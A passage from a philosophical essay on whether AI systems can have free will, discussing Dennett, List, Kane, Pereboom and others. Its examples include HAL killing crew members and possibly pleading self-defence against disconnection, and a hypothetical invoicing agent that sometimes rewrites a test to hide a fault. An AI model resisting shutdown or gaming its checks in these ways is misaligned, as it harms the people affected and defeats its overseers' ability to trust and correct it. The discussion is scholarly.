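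Common sense also gives Kane some support, since people tend to picture a free choice as a fork in the road. Dennett could answer that this picture is confused, and that a theory should keep whatever people would miss if they lost it. But Kane would miss the power to be the ultimate source of his own ends. Dennett can show that courts, friendships and plans work without that power, but he can't show that Kane is wrong to want it. List's repair restores the fork in the road, but it doesn't meet Kane's full demand either, because it doesn't make anyone the ultimate source of their own ends.

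### What Dennett said about machines

Dennett applied these ideas to a computer in *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), a chapter about the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer, HAL, kills most of the crew. MIT Press republished the chapter online as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020). In law, murder requires a guilty mind. Dennett notes that this means a state such as a purpose or a belief, and doesn't require guilt, remorse or any other feeling.

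Dennett begins with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. He insists that Deep Blue, not its programmers, won that game. The programmers never found the winning moves and would not have dared to play some of them. They deserve congratulations the way Kasparov's teachers do when he wins. So Dennett is willing to credit a deterministic program with making choices, but only about chess.

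Dennett was not willing to hold Deep Blue morally responsible. It has no information about anything outside chess, and it cannot do wrong within chess because it cannot consider cheating. It also lacks what he calls higher-order intentionality, which he considered necessary for moral responsibility. This means having beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires. Deep Blue avoids searching the same line of play twice only because its designers built that in. It cannot notice that its way of evaluating positions is poor and decide to change it.

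HAL does seem to have beliefs about his own state of mind, since he says that he can't rid himself of a suspicion about the mission. Dennett thought that a real HAL would probably need a body and something like a childhood to learn enough about human life, but only because nobody could write all that knowledge by hand in a reasonable time. Once one such machine existed, a factory could make thousands of copies. A copy with a false past would have the same abilities and moral standing as the original. In this chapter, Dennett saw no obstacle in principle to a responsible machine.

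Dennett also asks whether HAL has an excuse. HAL might be insane, or he might be like a victim of brainwashing if his training left him unable to think for himself. For Dennett, thinking for oneself means being "moved by reasons", so that new evidence and good arguments can change what one does. HAL might also plead self-defence, because the crew planned to disconnect him and he may not have known that they could switch him back on. Dennett gives no final verdict, but a court would consider the same excuses for a person.

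Twenty-two years later, he was less welcoming in "What Can We Do?", his chapter in the collection *Possible Minds* (2019). He argued that the AI systems of the time depended on what people had written and could not think critically about their own thinking and goals. He called them tools, not agents, because nobody could move them by giving them reasons. He also thought we should keep AI systems as tools. He argued that a robot with a backup copy has little to lose, so it could not make a credible promise, and punishment would mean little to it.

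Dennett's last major warning, *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), an essay in *The Atlantic*, calls for laws against AI systems that pass for human beings. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he describes them as "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", able to destroy economies and human freedom. He meant the kind of freedom he had always defended, which is people's control over themselves. He feared that such systems would weaken it by manipulating people's fears and attention. He also wrote that people find it almost impossible not to take the intentional stance towards anything that talks sensibly.

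Some readers found this inconsistent. *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* points out that Dennett had spent years rejecting philosophical zombies on the ground that a being indistinguishable from a conscious person would be conscious, which seems to leave no room for a counterfeit person. Dennett has a fair answer. A zombie would match a person in everything it could ever do, whereas a chatbot might match one only for the length of a conversation, just as a forged banknote looks right until someone checks it properly.

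The chapter in *Possible Minds* is harder to reconcile with Dennett's earlier work. Deep Blue was an intentional system by the criterion of *True Believers*, and he had praised it for beating Kasparov. If he later denied that much more flexible systems were agents, he must have come to mean something stronger by "agent", probably one that can be held to reasons and promises. He seems never to have said exactly what separates an intentional system from an agent in this stronger sense.

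His doubts do count against calling such systems free in his own sense. List notes that for Dennett, the free will worth wanting is the kind that supports moral responsibility. A system that cannot examine its goals or respond to reasons would lack this, even if it plays chess well. List separates free will from responsibility, so a system could lack what Dennett found missing in machines and still have free will as List defines it. Anyone who uses Dennett's tools to ascribe free will to an AI system should therefore say whether they mean Dennett's sense or List's.

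The tools are still usable despite these doubts, because a machine could in principle acquire the abilities Dennett found missing, and we can test for them from the outside. The firm could tell the invoicing agent that its repair will break last year's accounts and see whether it changes its plan. It could also give the agent a bad reason to change and see whether it keeps to the plan. Dennett's warning about counterfeit people is a reason to prefer tests like these to the impression an agent makes in conversation. A fluent remark in a log may persuade a reader that the agent cares about honest totals, but only its record over many jobs would show whether that belief predicts its behavior.

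## List's three conditions for free will in AI

List applies the same test for free will to people, animals and machines. In the final version of his paper, dated August 2025, List sets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** the system can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** there are different courses of action that it could take.
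- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions are the "difference-making causes" of what it does.

List takes each condition to be necessary and the three together to be sufficient, "perhaps with some fine-tuning". Rocks and tomatoes fail because they aren't agents, as List (2019) noted in *The naturalistic case for free will part 2*. The claim that the conditions are sufficient is more controversial. For example, *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 critique, accepts all three as necessary but adds further requirements.

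A self-driving car shows how the test works. The car has right of way at a junction, but a van is coming fast along the side road. The car stops, and the van drives through without slowing down.

Suppose the car's program chooses the action with the lowest expected penalty, a much simpler method than real programs use. Each second of delay adds 1 point and a collision adds 1,000. Stopping would take six seconds, so its penalty is 6 points. The program estimates a 2% chance of a collision if the car drives on, so the expected penalty for driving on is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 points. The car therefore stops.

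### Beliefs and goals

List defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved or a ranking of such states, which can be numerical. By these definitions, the car's estimate of 2% could be a belief and its scale of how bad each outcome would be could be a desire, whether or not the car feels anything.

To count the car as an intentional agent, though, we need good reason to think that it acts on what it represents. Labelling a number in its memory "chance of collision" doesn't make that number a belief. We would have better evidence if the car also stopped for a tractor or a half-hidden cyclist, but drove past a picture of a van on a billboard.

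Language models are a harder case. Some critics call them "stochastic parrots" because they think the models merely produce outputs that statistically fit their inputs. A model may also give one user an answer that contradicts what it told another. This makes it harder to count the model as an agent on List's account, which requires agents to have fairly stable beliefs.

In reply, List cites the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that a system trained only to predict text might develop beliefs as a by-product, since an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. They regard the question as largely empirical. List also cites experiments by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that reliably encode places and times. The models' representations of space and time also held up when the prompts varied. These findings are better evidence that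 models represent the world than that they have goals.

List adds that developers have a practical reason to build systems with stable beliefs and goals, because people want explanations they can understand. A passenger who asks why the car stopped can understand that it expected the van to keep going, but she couldn't make sense of a list of several billion multiplications. This is a good reason to build such systems, but it doesn't show that any existing system has stable beliefs and goals.

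### Options

List argues that anyone who explains behaviour by beliefs and goals already assumes that the agent had options. Such an explanation typically has three steps:

1. The agent has a choice between different options.
2. It considers or evaluates them in the light of its goals, whether slowly or by instinct.
3. It chooses one of them on that basis.

Political scientists explain votes this way, and economists explain purchases this way. At the junction, the car could stop or drive on. It compared the costs of the two options, 6 and 20, and chose the option with the lower cost. This explanation assumes that the car had two options, because otherwise it would have had nothing to compare. List also points out that people who ask "why" usually have an alternative in mind. If the car had hit the van, investigators would ask why it drove on instead of stopping.

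An obvious objection is that the explanation may assume options the car didn't really have. The program scored the option of driving on, but that doesn't show that the car could have driven on, and List requires that this was really possible. In *Do group agents have free will?* (2023), he says that an agent has a choice only if what has happened so far allows at least two different continuations. He answers the objection by looking for these continuations at the level of beliefs and goals, rather than in the fine detail of the computation.

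If that answer works, a system we have good reason to explain as an agent will almost automatically meet the condition of alternative possibilities. The condition therefore does little to distinguish one AI system from another. It matters more in List's dispute with compatibilists who think free will doesn't need alternatives.

Harry Frankfurt gave those compatibilists their best-known example. Jones has a brain implant that will make him perform a certain action if he doesn't choose to do it himself. He does choose to, so the implant does nothing. Frankfurt thinks Jones acts freely even though he couldn't have avoided the action. The car would be in a similar position if it had a separate emergency brake that would always stop it if its main program chose to drive on.

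List replies that Jones still had two possibilities, since he could choose the action himself or have the implant force it on him. By the same reasoning, the car's main program could choose to stop or leave it to the emergency brake. List accepts that he may have to adjust his condition to cover alternative mental acts as well as bodily ones, which seems a small concession.

### Causal control

A person who raises her arm to vote controls the movement in a way that she doesn't control a reflex. List explains this by saying that her intention to vote makes the difference to whether her arm goes up. For a mental state to make the difference to an action, two things must be true:

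1. Without that state, the person would not perform the action.
2. With that state, she would also perform the action in other similar circumstances.

The car's estimate passes both tests. If the estimate had been 0.2% instead of 2%, driving on would have lost only 2 points, so the car would not have stopped. It would also have stopped for a different van on another afternoon if the estimate and the delay at stake had been the same. A stop caused by a jammed brake would have been more like a reflex, because it would have happened whatever the car's estimate was.

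One objection is that the electrical state of the car's chips was enough to make it stop, so a belief seems to play no causal role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* traces this worry to the principle that an event cannot have more than one sufficient cause. The same objection arises for people, with neurons in place of chips.

List and Menzies (2009) reply in *Nonreductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle* that a cause is something that makes a difference. The exact state of the chips includes a huge number of details that didn't affect whether the car stopped. If one stored digit had been different and the estimate had come out at 2.0001%, the car would still have stopped. The exact state therefore fails the first test, because the car would have stopped without it, but the estimate passes both tests.

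List gives an everyday example of this point in his interview with Nautilus. He asks a taxi driver to take him to Paddington Station one day and to St Pancras the next, and the driver does so each time. We would find it very hard to see what the two journeys have in common from the driver's neurons, but easy once we know that the driver wanted to take List where he had asked to go.

List also observes that we can usually influence people more effectively by giving them information and motives than by interfering with their brains. This may be less true of AI, because engineers can retrain a program or change its stored numbers directly. But List says a system has causal control if explanations in terms of beliefs and goals are *sometimes* better, meaning that they fit the evidence better, are more informative or are simpler. A system could meet this lenient standard even if engineers usually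 had good reason to look at the code instead.

### Good explanation as evidence

All three conditions rely on Dennett's idea that we should ask how best to explain a system's behaviour. Dennett defines agency by the success of such explanations, but List treats their success only as evidence of agency, just as the success of theories that assume gravity is evidence that gravity exists. He compares a good explanation to a driving licence, which is a sign that someone can drive but doesn't give them the ability.

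The difference matters if the evidence is misleading. Suppose engineers discovered that the car had no estimates or costs, only an enormous list of traffic situations with a fixed response to each. Its behaviour might still be just as easy to predict from the intentional stance. Under Dennett's definition, it would still be an intentional system, but List could conclude that it had only looked like an agent.

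List also departs from Dennett by insisting on alternative possibilities, as in his reading of Luther. His theory therefore requires more than Dennett's in two ways, because a free agent must really have the states we ascribe to it and must also have had another option. Both requirements make it harder to dismiss List's notion of free will as a mere way of talking.

### Thermostats and chess computers

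A thermostat seems to pass List's test too easily. We could say it believes the room is too cold, wants it to be warmer and chooses to turn on the heating. A chess computer is a stronger example, because it actually compares the available moves and picks the one with the highest score. Few people would say either has free will.

List answers that we shouldn't ascribe free will to a system unless seeing it as a choice-making agent is "explanatorily clearly superior" to not doing so. A thermostat fails this test because we can explain it well as a switch that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and ascribing beliefs and desires to it would explain nothing more.

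The same answer would exclude the car if it could only compare the two costs at this junction. We could replace its beliefs and goals with the rule "brake if the estimate is above 0.6%", the point at which the two costs are equal. Nobody could write such a short rule for a car that copes with roadworks, hand signals from police officers and children chasing footballs. For that car, an explanation that mentions what it expects and what it is trying to do may be clearly better.

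List's answer is less convincing for chess computers. He says we could describe one as a deterministic system with a rule that takes it from each position to the next. But there are far too many positions for anyone to write out the rule case by case. The practical way to state it is that the computer makes the move with the highest score, which sounds very much like choosing. List partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says someone might argue that such a description hasn't really removed choice.

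List could reply that a non-agential description counts if it is possible in principle, even if nobody could use it. That would exclude the chess computer, but it would also exclude every other program, because someone with enough time could trace any of them step by step. If the description has to be usable in practice, a strong chess program may pass the test. He could perhaps accept that and grant the program a very narrow kind of free will, but he says that ascribing free will to it would be an over-interpretation.

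### From "indispensable" to "good reasons"

List changed the test while revising the paper. The table shows what each version requires, first in general and then in the reply about thermostats.

| Version | General test | Reply about thermostats |
|---|---|---|
| November/December 2024 | Seeing the system as an agent is "explanatorily indispensable" | "explanatorily indispensable" |
| March 2025 | There are "good explanatory reasons" to see it as one | "explanatorily superior" |
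| August 2025 | There are "good explanatory reasons" to see it as one | "explanatorily clearly superior" |

List took the word "indispensable" from his defence of human free will. *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* argues that free will is real because we need it to explain what people do. Applying the same standard to AI is a problem because engineers can inspect a program far more closely than anyone can inspect a brain. In the 2024 draft, List allowed that an AI system might qualify if it was so complex as to "rule out" explanations that don't mention beliefs and goals. If "rule out" is taken literally, no program is that complex, because engineers can always trace its arithmetic.

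By March 2025, List required only that such explanations be "practically infeasible", which makes the test much easier for an AI system to pass. Given a few months, the engineers who built the self-driving car might be able to reconstruct every calculation that led to the stop. That would count against the car's having free will on a strict reading of the 2024 test. It wouldn't matter much under the later versions, because "it expected the van to keep going" would still be a far better explanation for most purposes.

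The new wording also fits List's view that explanation is only evidence. We normally accept that something exists without requiring every other explanation to be impossible. But "good explanatory reasons" would be too weak on its own, since an engineer may have a good reason to say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold when a draught has cooled only its sensor. The requirement of clear superiority excludes the thermostat, although it appears only in a reply to an objection and not in the abstract.

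"Clearly superior" is also vague. An accident investigator and a passenger may want different explanations of the same stop, and List doesn't say whose purposes determine which explanation is superior. He may see the revision as smaller than it looks, since all three versions end with the question of whether the system is "best explained" as an agent.

### Bearers, degrees and corporations

List accepts that it would be odd to say that a phone acquires free will when its owner installs an app. He says that free will would belong to the whole AI system, made up of the computer and its software, and not to the computer as a physical device, just as we say that a person has free will, not that her brain does. At the junction, then, the driving system would be what freely stopped, if anything did. It seems to follow that a thousand cars running the same software would be a thousand separate bearers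 of free will.

These systems could have more or less free will, depending on how rich their beliefs and goals are, how many options they have, and how much control they have over what they do. The car has only a few options at the junction. List imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody has defined in advance. The drone would have much more scope.

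The philosopher Sven Nyholm objects that such machines don't act on their own, because people start, supervise and manage them. He would rather describe the car's journey as a collaboration between people and a machine. List replies that a system can exercise free will while it is making choices, even if it does nothing until someone gives it a task. He compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year.

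List thinks that corporations can also have free will, for the same reasons. In *Do group agents have free will?*, he describes a board deciding whether to install a safety device. The members agree to install it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the firm can afford it. Suppose one of three directors doubts that the danger is serious, another doubts that the device works and the third doubts that the firm can afford it. If they vote on each point separately, each passes by two votes to one, so the firm is committed to installing a device that all three directors oppose.

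None of the directors individually reached the firm's decision, and List concludes that the firm has attitudes of its own. Economists also routinely explain firms' behaviour by treating them as agents that maximise profit. If a firm can be an agent even though its members disagree with its decision, a machine might be one even though its parts have no beliefs.

Disagreement over whether firms are agents weakens the parallel. The political theorist Lars Moen argues that treating groups as agents doesn't help us explain or predict their behaviour when the groups have false beliefs. Others may find free will in a company so implausible that they take the parallel as a reason to reject List's conditions. But courts already hold firms responsible for what they do, which makes it less strange to think that something other than a human can make a decision.

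### Maier's argument from decision theory

John Maier reached a similar conclusion in July 2023, over a year before List's first draft. List calls Maier's essay the closest precursor to his own paper. Maier starts from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among options. He says an agent has free will if it regularly faces several options and really chooses among them. Like List, he leaves moral responsibility out of the definition.

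Maier recognises that decision theory can usefully model things that aren't agents, such as marionettes and drones. He therefore asks whether the model is true of an AI system, not only whether it is useful. He argues inductively that it may be true, and offers this conclusion as the best hypothesis rather than a proven one. AlphaZero, for instance, appears to consider its possible moves and pick one, as a human player does, and he is not convinced by any of the objections to taking this appearance at face value.

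List's conditions give us more to test than the appearance of choice does. We could check whether AlphaZero's evaluation of a position makes the difference to its move, and whether we can explain its play equally well without mentioning goals. Maier and List may also disagree about game-playing programs. Maier uses one as his main example of a system that seems to choose, while List uses one as an example of what his test should exclude. List's chess computer is simpler than AlphaZero, but he doesn't say how complicated a chess program would have to be for him to change his mind.

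List is more cautious than Maier about AI in general. In *Free Will Is Real*, an interview with Horgan about List's 2019 book, he said that complex robots of the future "might well satisfy" the three conditions. By 2025 he thought we had good reasons to see many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. Even so, he says his aim is to set out the criteria for free will in AI, and he doesn't claim that any current system meets all three conditions. Martela, who uses the same conditions, does make that claim.

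## Views on which determinism excludes free will

List's conditions allow a program to have free will even if every step of its computation follows from the one before. Libertarians and most free-will sceptics reject this because they are incompatibilists, who think free will can't exist if determinism is true. Many in both camps accept the same argument for this view.

### The consequence argument

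Philosophers call it the consequence argument, and its best-known defender is Peter van Inwagen. Van Inwagen (1983), in *Three Arguments for incompatibilism*, sets it out in three ways, but the main idea fits into five steps:

1. If determinism is true, the remote past and the laws of nature together entail everything that people do now.
2. Nobody has any power over the remote past.
3. Nobody has any power over the laws of nature.
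4. If nobody has power over certain facts, nobody has power over what those facts entail.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody has any power over what they do now.

The first three steps are hard to deny, so critics have concentrated on the fourth. Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample in 1996. Suppose a coin stayed in a woman's pocket all day. It didn't land heads, and she had no power over that fact, since she couldn't have guaranteed heads. The same is true of tails. Together, these facts entail that the coin landed neither heads nor tails, but she did have power over that, because she could have tossed it. Philosophers usually repair the argument by counting someone as having power over a fact if she could have done something that *might* have made it false. On that definition, the woman had power over all three facts, so the counterexample fails.

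The argument also applies to a single program, even if the world is not deterministic. When the invoicing agent runs from seed 1, its weights, instruction, temperature and seed entail the repair, given the rules of arithmetic. An engineer could have chosen another seed, but the agent had no power over any of these things. Letting the agent pick its own seed wouldn't change this, because its pick would follow from an earlier state that it didn't choose.

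Dennett could accept the conclusion about power and still call the repair free, because he denied that a free act requires an alternative. Compatibilists who think it does require one have to reject a step in the argument, usually by giving "power" a weaker meaning. Libertarians and sceptics keep the ordinary meaning. Libertarians are more confident of free will than of determinism, so they conclude that some choices are not determined.

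### Kane's self-forming actions

Robert Kane's theory is the most developed account of what such choices would be like. In *Libertarianism*, Kane (2009) says that free will requires the power to originate some of one's own ends, which he calls "ultimate responsibility". Suppose the woman who signed her lease is so careful that she was bound to read it twice. For Kane, she is ultimately responsible for reading it twice only if she helped to make herself careful through earlier choices. But her character may have caused those choices too. Unless some earlier choice had no sufficient cause, the chain of causes runs back to before she was born.

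Kane calls the choices that end the chain self-forming actions. His main example is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She is torn between stopping, out of conscience, and going on, out of ambition. Kane suggests that this conflict creates indeterminacy in her brain, and that she is making two efforts at once, each interfering with the other. Whichever effort succeeds, she has done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. According to Information Philosopher's *Robert Kane’s Libertarianism*, she has excellent reasons for either choice and can take responsibility for whichever she makes.

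Few choices are like this, and Kane's view doesn't require many. He can agree with Dennett that Luther was unable to recant and still acted freely, provided that Luther's earlier self-forming actions helped make him the man he was.

Other libertarians appeal to agent causation, the view that the agent herself causes a free choice, and that this is different from her beliefs, desires or brain events causing it. Roderick Chisholm compared such an agent to a prime mover, because she starts a chain of events without anything making her start it. Timothy O'Connor has argued that this power could emerge from the right kind of physical organisation. If so, a machine could potentially have it. But it is hard to see how anyone could test for it, because an engineer examining the invoicing agent would find only events that cause other events, as would a neuroscientist examining the firm's bookkeeper.

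### Adding a physical source of chance

An engineer could easily give a program the indeterminism that libertarians require. Suppose the firm replaces the agent's pseudo-random number generator with a chip that gets its numbers from quantum events. On the usual interpretation of quantum physics, nothing that happens beforehand determines those numbers. If the agent has a 0.7 probability of making the repair and a 0.3 probability of rewriting the test, its complete state just before the draw is compatible with either action, so the consequence argument no longer applies to it.

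Randomness doesn't seem to make an agent any freer. In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) says that quantum chance "adds only randomness to decision making processes, not freedom". Farnsworth (2017), in *Can A Robot Have Free Will?*, likewise writes that "randomness is not a choice". The physicist Mark Hadley, in *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, imagines recording the output of a quantum device and cutting it into the gear wheels of a clockwork automaton. An outside observer couldn't tell this automaton from one that used the quantum device directly.

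People face the same difficulty, which philosophers call the luck objection. *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) explains one version, the "Mind argument", named after the journal *Mind*. According to this argument, an act that happens by chance is not under the agent's control, and so is not free. Van Inwagen takes the argument seriously, although he is a libertarian. He imagines God returning the world a thousand times to the moment before a woman decides whether to lie. If she lies in about half of the replays, it is hard to see how the outcome of the next one could be up to her.

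An engineer could run something close to this experiment on the invoicing agent. She would save the agent's state just before the draw and run it from there a thousand times with the quantum chip. About 700 runs would end in the repair and 300 in a rewritten test, and nothing in the agent before the draw would distinguish the two groups. The agent's scores favour the repair, so the chip makes it act against them in about three runs out of ten. If the two scores were exactly equal, a random tie-break would not make the agent act against its scores, and it would keep the agent from getting stuck. But it would add only variation, because the agent would have no more control over how the tie was broken.

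Kane replies that chance doesn't always remove control. If a man brings his arm down on a glass table in anger and the glass breaks, he can't blame chance, even if undetermined events in his nerves might have weakened the blow, because he was trying to break it. In a self-forming action, the agent is trying to achieve each of the possible outcomes. A number from a chip is not an attempt to do anything, so Kane can say that the modified invoicing agent still has no free will.

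Following Kane's reply, an engineer might build a better candidate by giving an agent two processes, one working to correct the totals and the other to meet a deadline, and letting physical noise affect which succeeds. This would resemble the conflict in Kane's businesswoman example, but both aims would still have come from training. To be ultimately responsible for them, the agent would need a history of undetermined choices that changed its later aims. An agent with fixed weights can build up such a history only in its notes. One that kept learning from its own choices could come closer, so Kane's theory sets a very high standard for free will in AI but doesn't obviously rule it out.

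Whether people meet the standard is also in doubt. *Can Self-Forming Actions Dispel Worries about Luck?* (2017) argues that Kane can't explain responsibility for one self-forming action by pointing to earlier ones. A child's first such action has no earlier one behind it, so if it was luck, later choices seem to depend on luck too. Critics add that nothing explains why the businesswoman stopped *instead of* going on, since she had the same reasons whichever she chose. Defenders answer that her conscience explains why she stopped, even if it didn't guarantee that she would. In recent doctoral work, Fiorello (2025) tries to answer the luck objection by combining Kane's theory with the idea that a person's identity is a kind of story. That might explain why a choice belongs to the person, but it is less clear that it gives the person more control when choosing.

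### Free will as unpredictability

Some proposals for artificial free will nevertheless rely heavily on randomness. Alžběta Krausová and Hananel Hazan made one in *Beyond AI* (2013), edited by Romportl, Ircing and colleagues. They describe free will as a force that can set its own purposes and change them "deliberately and unpredictably", much as a driver can leave her usual route whenever she feels like it. They think a system that can't depart from its rules may never reach an original understanding of anything. Because software produces only pseudo-random numbers, they recommend a quantum generator, so that the machine can make a completely illogical decision at any time.

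Krausová and Hazan concede that even if a machine perfectly copied the brain's activity, we could only presume that it had free will. Their proposal also faces the luck objection. Randomness may help a program explore and make discoveries by trying unlikely moves, but that is a reason to value variety, which a roulette wheel also produces without having free will.

In *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, Sanchis (2018) combines randomness with rational choice. On his definition, an agent has free will if it can make a predictable choice and then immediately replace it with a random one. His example is an agent that has to travel a few kilometres. It drives in the rain, cycles under a grey sky and walks in fine weather. One sunny day it decides to walk, but an internal switch makes it reconsider. It then picks at random from driving, cycling, walking and staying where it is. If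 all four are equally likely, it still has a one in four chance of walking.

Sanchis designed this model partly to exclude chess programs. Under his definition, though, a programmer could give a chess program free will by adding a switch that sometimes replaced its best move with a random one. The program would play worse, with no obvious gain. Sanchis also says that the quality of the random function is secondary, so an ordinary pseudo-random generator would do. A libertarian would object that the whole process could then be deterministic.

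List also cites a 2025 paper by Hadley when discussing the idea that free will requires unpredictability, which List rejects. In earlier work, Hadley denies that unpredictability is a test of free will, since a few cogs in a box can make a clockwork toy unpredictable to anyone who can't see inside. He is more interested in how an agent responds to a challenge. *Free Will and Physics* (Hadley, 2005) describes a deterministic algorithm that recognises attempts to predict it and tends to resist them. Hadley later proposed giving an agent a goal of "independence", which it meets by doing otherwise when someone challenges it. For example, an agent that always signs with its right hand would use its left if someone asked whether it had to use the right.

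This is closer to acting for a reason than a random switch is, because the agent switches hands to show that it can. As a test of free will, however, it favours contrary agents. Hadley says that an alien that always acted logically, whatever anyone dared it to do, would look like an automaton. But a person who refuses every dare to put her hand in a fire may just have good sense. An invoicing agent that rewrote the test because someone bet that it wouldn't would be worse at bookkeeping and would not be more clearly free.

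List replies to the demand for unpredictability with an example from his own life. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends can predict that he won't order one in a restaurant. He still chooses his drink, and they can predict his choice because they understand his reasons. The invoicing agent might be predictable in the same way if it always corrected faults because it aimed at correct totals.

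List's reply works well against anyone who thinks free will requires unpredictability. It doesn't answer Kane, who can agree that predictable choices are often free, as long as the person helped to form the preferences behind them. Kane objects to determinism, and a deterministic process can be impossible to predict in practice. Lloyd argues that a decision produced by such a process can be unpredictable even to whoever is making it.

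### A machine that believes it is free

In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum (2022) define free will as "the ability to violate physics". By this definition, no person, animal or machine has free will, because nothing can violate physics. Quantum physics doesn't change this, because its laws still fix the probabilities of each outcome. They still argue that a deterministic robot in a deterministic world could "rightly and firmly believe" in its own free will, and they use the time it takes to reach a decision to explain why it could feel free.

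They call their robot's design a Conscious Turing Machine. At every tick of its clock, many processors compete to put a small piece of information into a short-term memory, which then broadcasts the winner to all of them. Suppose the robot is playing chess, and one processor wins the competition with the message that several moves are possible. Other processors then suggest moves and work out the consequences, and some of their results are broadcast in turn. Until this computation ends, the robot knows only that it has options and will take the one it judges best, but it doesn't know which move that will be.

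Blum and Blum say that the feeling of free will comes from the robot's recognising that it has a choice and needs to think more to make it, together with its knowledge that the decision comes from inside itself. They disagree with Lloyd, who thinks the feeling comes from being unable to predict one's own decision. Because the broadcasts include only part of what the robot's processors do, a decision may sometimes seem to come from nowhere.

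By Blum and Blum's own definition, a robot that believes it has free will is wrong, so it can't believe this "rightly". It can rightly believe that it has options to compare and that its own computation will settle which one it takes. Blum and Blum call choosing in this way "the exercise of free will", and it is close to what List means by free will. But their definition of free will itself is stronger than almost anybody needs. Kane requires only that the laws of physics leave some choices open, not that people break those laws. Blum and Blum give a plausible account of how a deterministic machine could come to think of itself as free, but their denial of free will depends on a definition that most libertarians would reject too.

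### If nobody has free will

Derk Pereboom, an American philosopher, is sceptical that we have free will, though he does not define it as something magical. He argues that if earlier causes determine our choices, those causes are ultimately beyond our control, and he supports this by comparing determined people with manipulated ones. If our choices are undetermined events, he thinks they are too much a matter of luck. Agent causation would give us the control we need, but Pereboom thinks we have no good evidence for it. He argues that if physics fixes the probabilities of our movements, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for the free choices of millions of agents to always match those probabilities.

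In *Determined* (2023), the Stanford neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues that the causes of behaviour leave no gap where a free choice could enter. To explain why a man pulled a trigger, he looks at the man's neurons a second earlier, his hormones that morning, his adolescence, his childhood, his genes and the culture of his ancestors. Mitchell (2025), in *Undetermined*, says this view treats the mind as a preconfigured algorithm that gives a single answer in every situation. He replies that people adjust the algorithm as they go, because nobody could prepare for every new situation. This is a good objection to the word "preconfigured", but Sapolsky can say that each adjustment also has causes. A language-model agent also adapts to new text while it works, and that alone wouldn't persuade a sceptic that it was free.

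List's objection is that without free will we would have to describe people as we describe air molecules, and stop explaining their actions by their reasons. That would be a serious problem for a sceptic who denied that people have reasons or act on them, but Pereboom doesn't deny this. He can say that the bookkeeper corrected the totals because she wanted them to be right, while denying that she deserves praise in the most basic sense, which means deserving it simply because of what she did, regardless of any good the praise would do. She didn't choose the genes and upbringing that made her honest, just as the invoicing agent didn't choose its training.

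Sceptics about free will hold that neither people nor AI systems have it, so the useful question is how to correct them and protect others from harm. Pereboom compares dangerous offenders to carriers of a serious disease. We may quarantine carriers who did nothing wrong, but only as far as safety requires, and we owe them decent treatment. Sapolsky compares dangerous offenders to a car whose brakes have failed, which its owner should keep off the road but not blame.

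In practice, the same aims lead to different measures for a person and an AI agent. If the bookkeeper falsifies a total, her employer can explain the harm, supervise her and give her a chance to win back trust. A reprimand may change how she works for years. If the agent rewrites a test to hide a fault, a reprimand affects it only while the words remain in its context or notes, because its weights don't change. The firm would do better to remove its permission to edit tests or ask the developer to retrain it. Retraining could correct every copy at once, though it could give them all the same new fault. Confinement takes away part of a person's life, so a sceptic needs strong evidence of danger before supporting it. Switching off the agent needs much less justification, unless there is reason to think it can suffer.

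## The objection that an AI's goals are not its own

Many people who think humans have free will would still deny that the invoicing agent has it. They would say that the bookkeeper has her own reasons for wanting correct totals, while the agent aims for them only because a company built it to do so. The agent could meet all three of List's conditions and still face this objection, because List sets no condition on where a system's goals come from.

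### How people give an agent its goals

People shape an agent's goals at several stages. The developer first trains the model to predict text that people wrote, which teaches it how people describe and pursue their aims. Next, the developer uses further training, often reinforcement learning, to get the behaviour it prefers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Finally, the firm that uses the agent gives it an instruction, such as to get a test to pass.

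Nyholm's objection that machines don't act on their own is mainly about the instructions they are given. List's comparison with a hibernating animal doesn't fully answer it, because a bear wakes up hungry, whereas the agent has nothing to pursue until the firm gives it a task. List also imagines robotic pets that take the initiative in pursuing a long-term goal such as companionship. Such a pet wouldn't wait for instructions, but it would still seek companionship only because a manufacturer built it to. Giving a machine more initiative therefore doesn't answer the objection that its goals are not its own, which is strongest when it is about training.

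### Ernie and Professor Plum

Philosophers have used stories about designed people to test whether determinism rules out free will. Mickelson (2017), in *The Routledge Companion to Free Will*, compares two of the best known. In Alfred Mele's story, a goddess called Diana knows the laws and the complete state of her deterministic universe. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she creates a zygote in a woman, arranging its atoms so that it will grow into a man who brings the event about. Thirty years later this man, Ernie, thinks carefully about what to do, judges that a certain action would be best and performs it, as Diana had worked out he would. He is sane, well informed and unusually self-controlled, and nobody has coerced him.

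Mele's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. The way Ernie's zygote came to exist doesn't differ, in any respect that matters for freedom and responsibility, from the way a normal human zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. So no human being who grows from a normal zygote in a deterministic universe is morally responsible for anything.

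Derk Pereboom's comparison of determined people with manipulated ones reaches a similar conclusion more gradually. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White after some selfish reasoning:

1. Neuroscientists created Plum and control him with a radio-like device, producing every one of his mental states from moment to moment.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him at the start to reason selfishly much of the time, but they can't control him directly afterwards.
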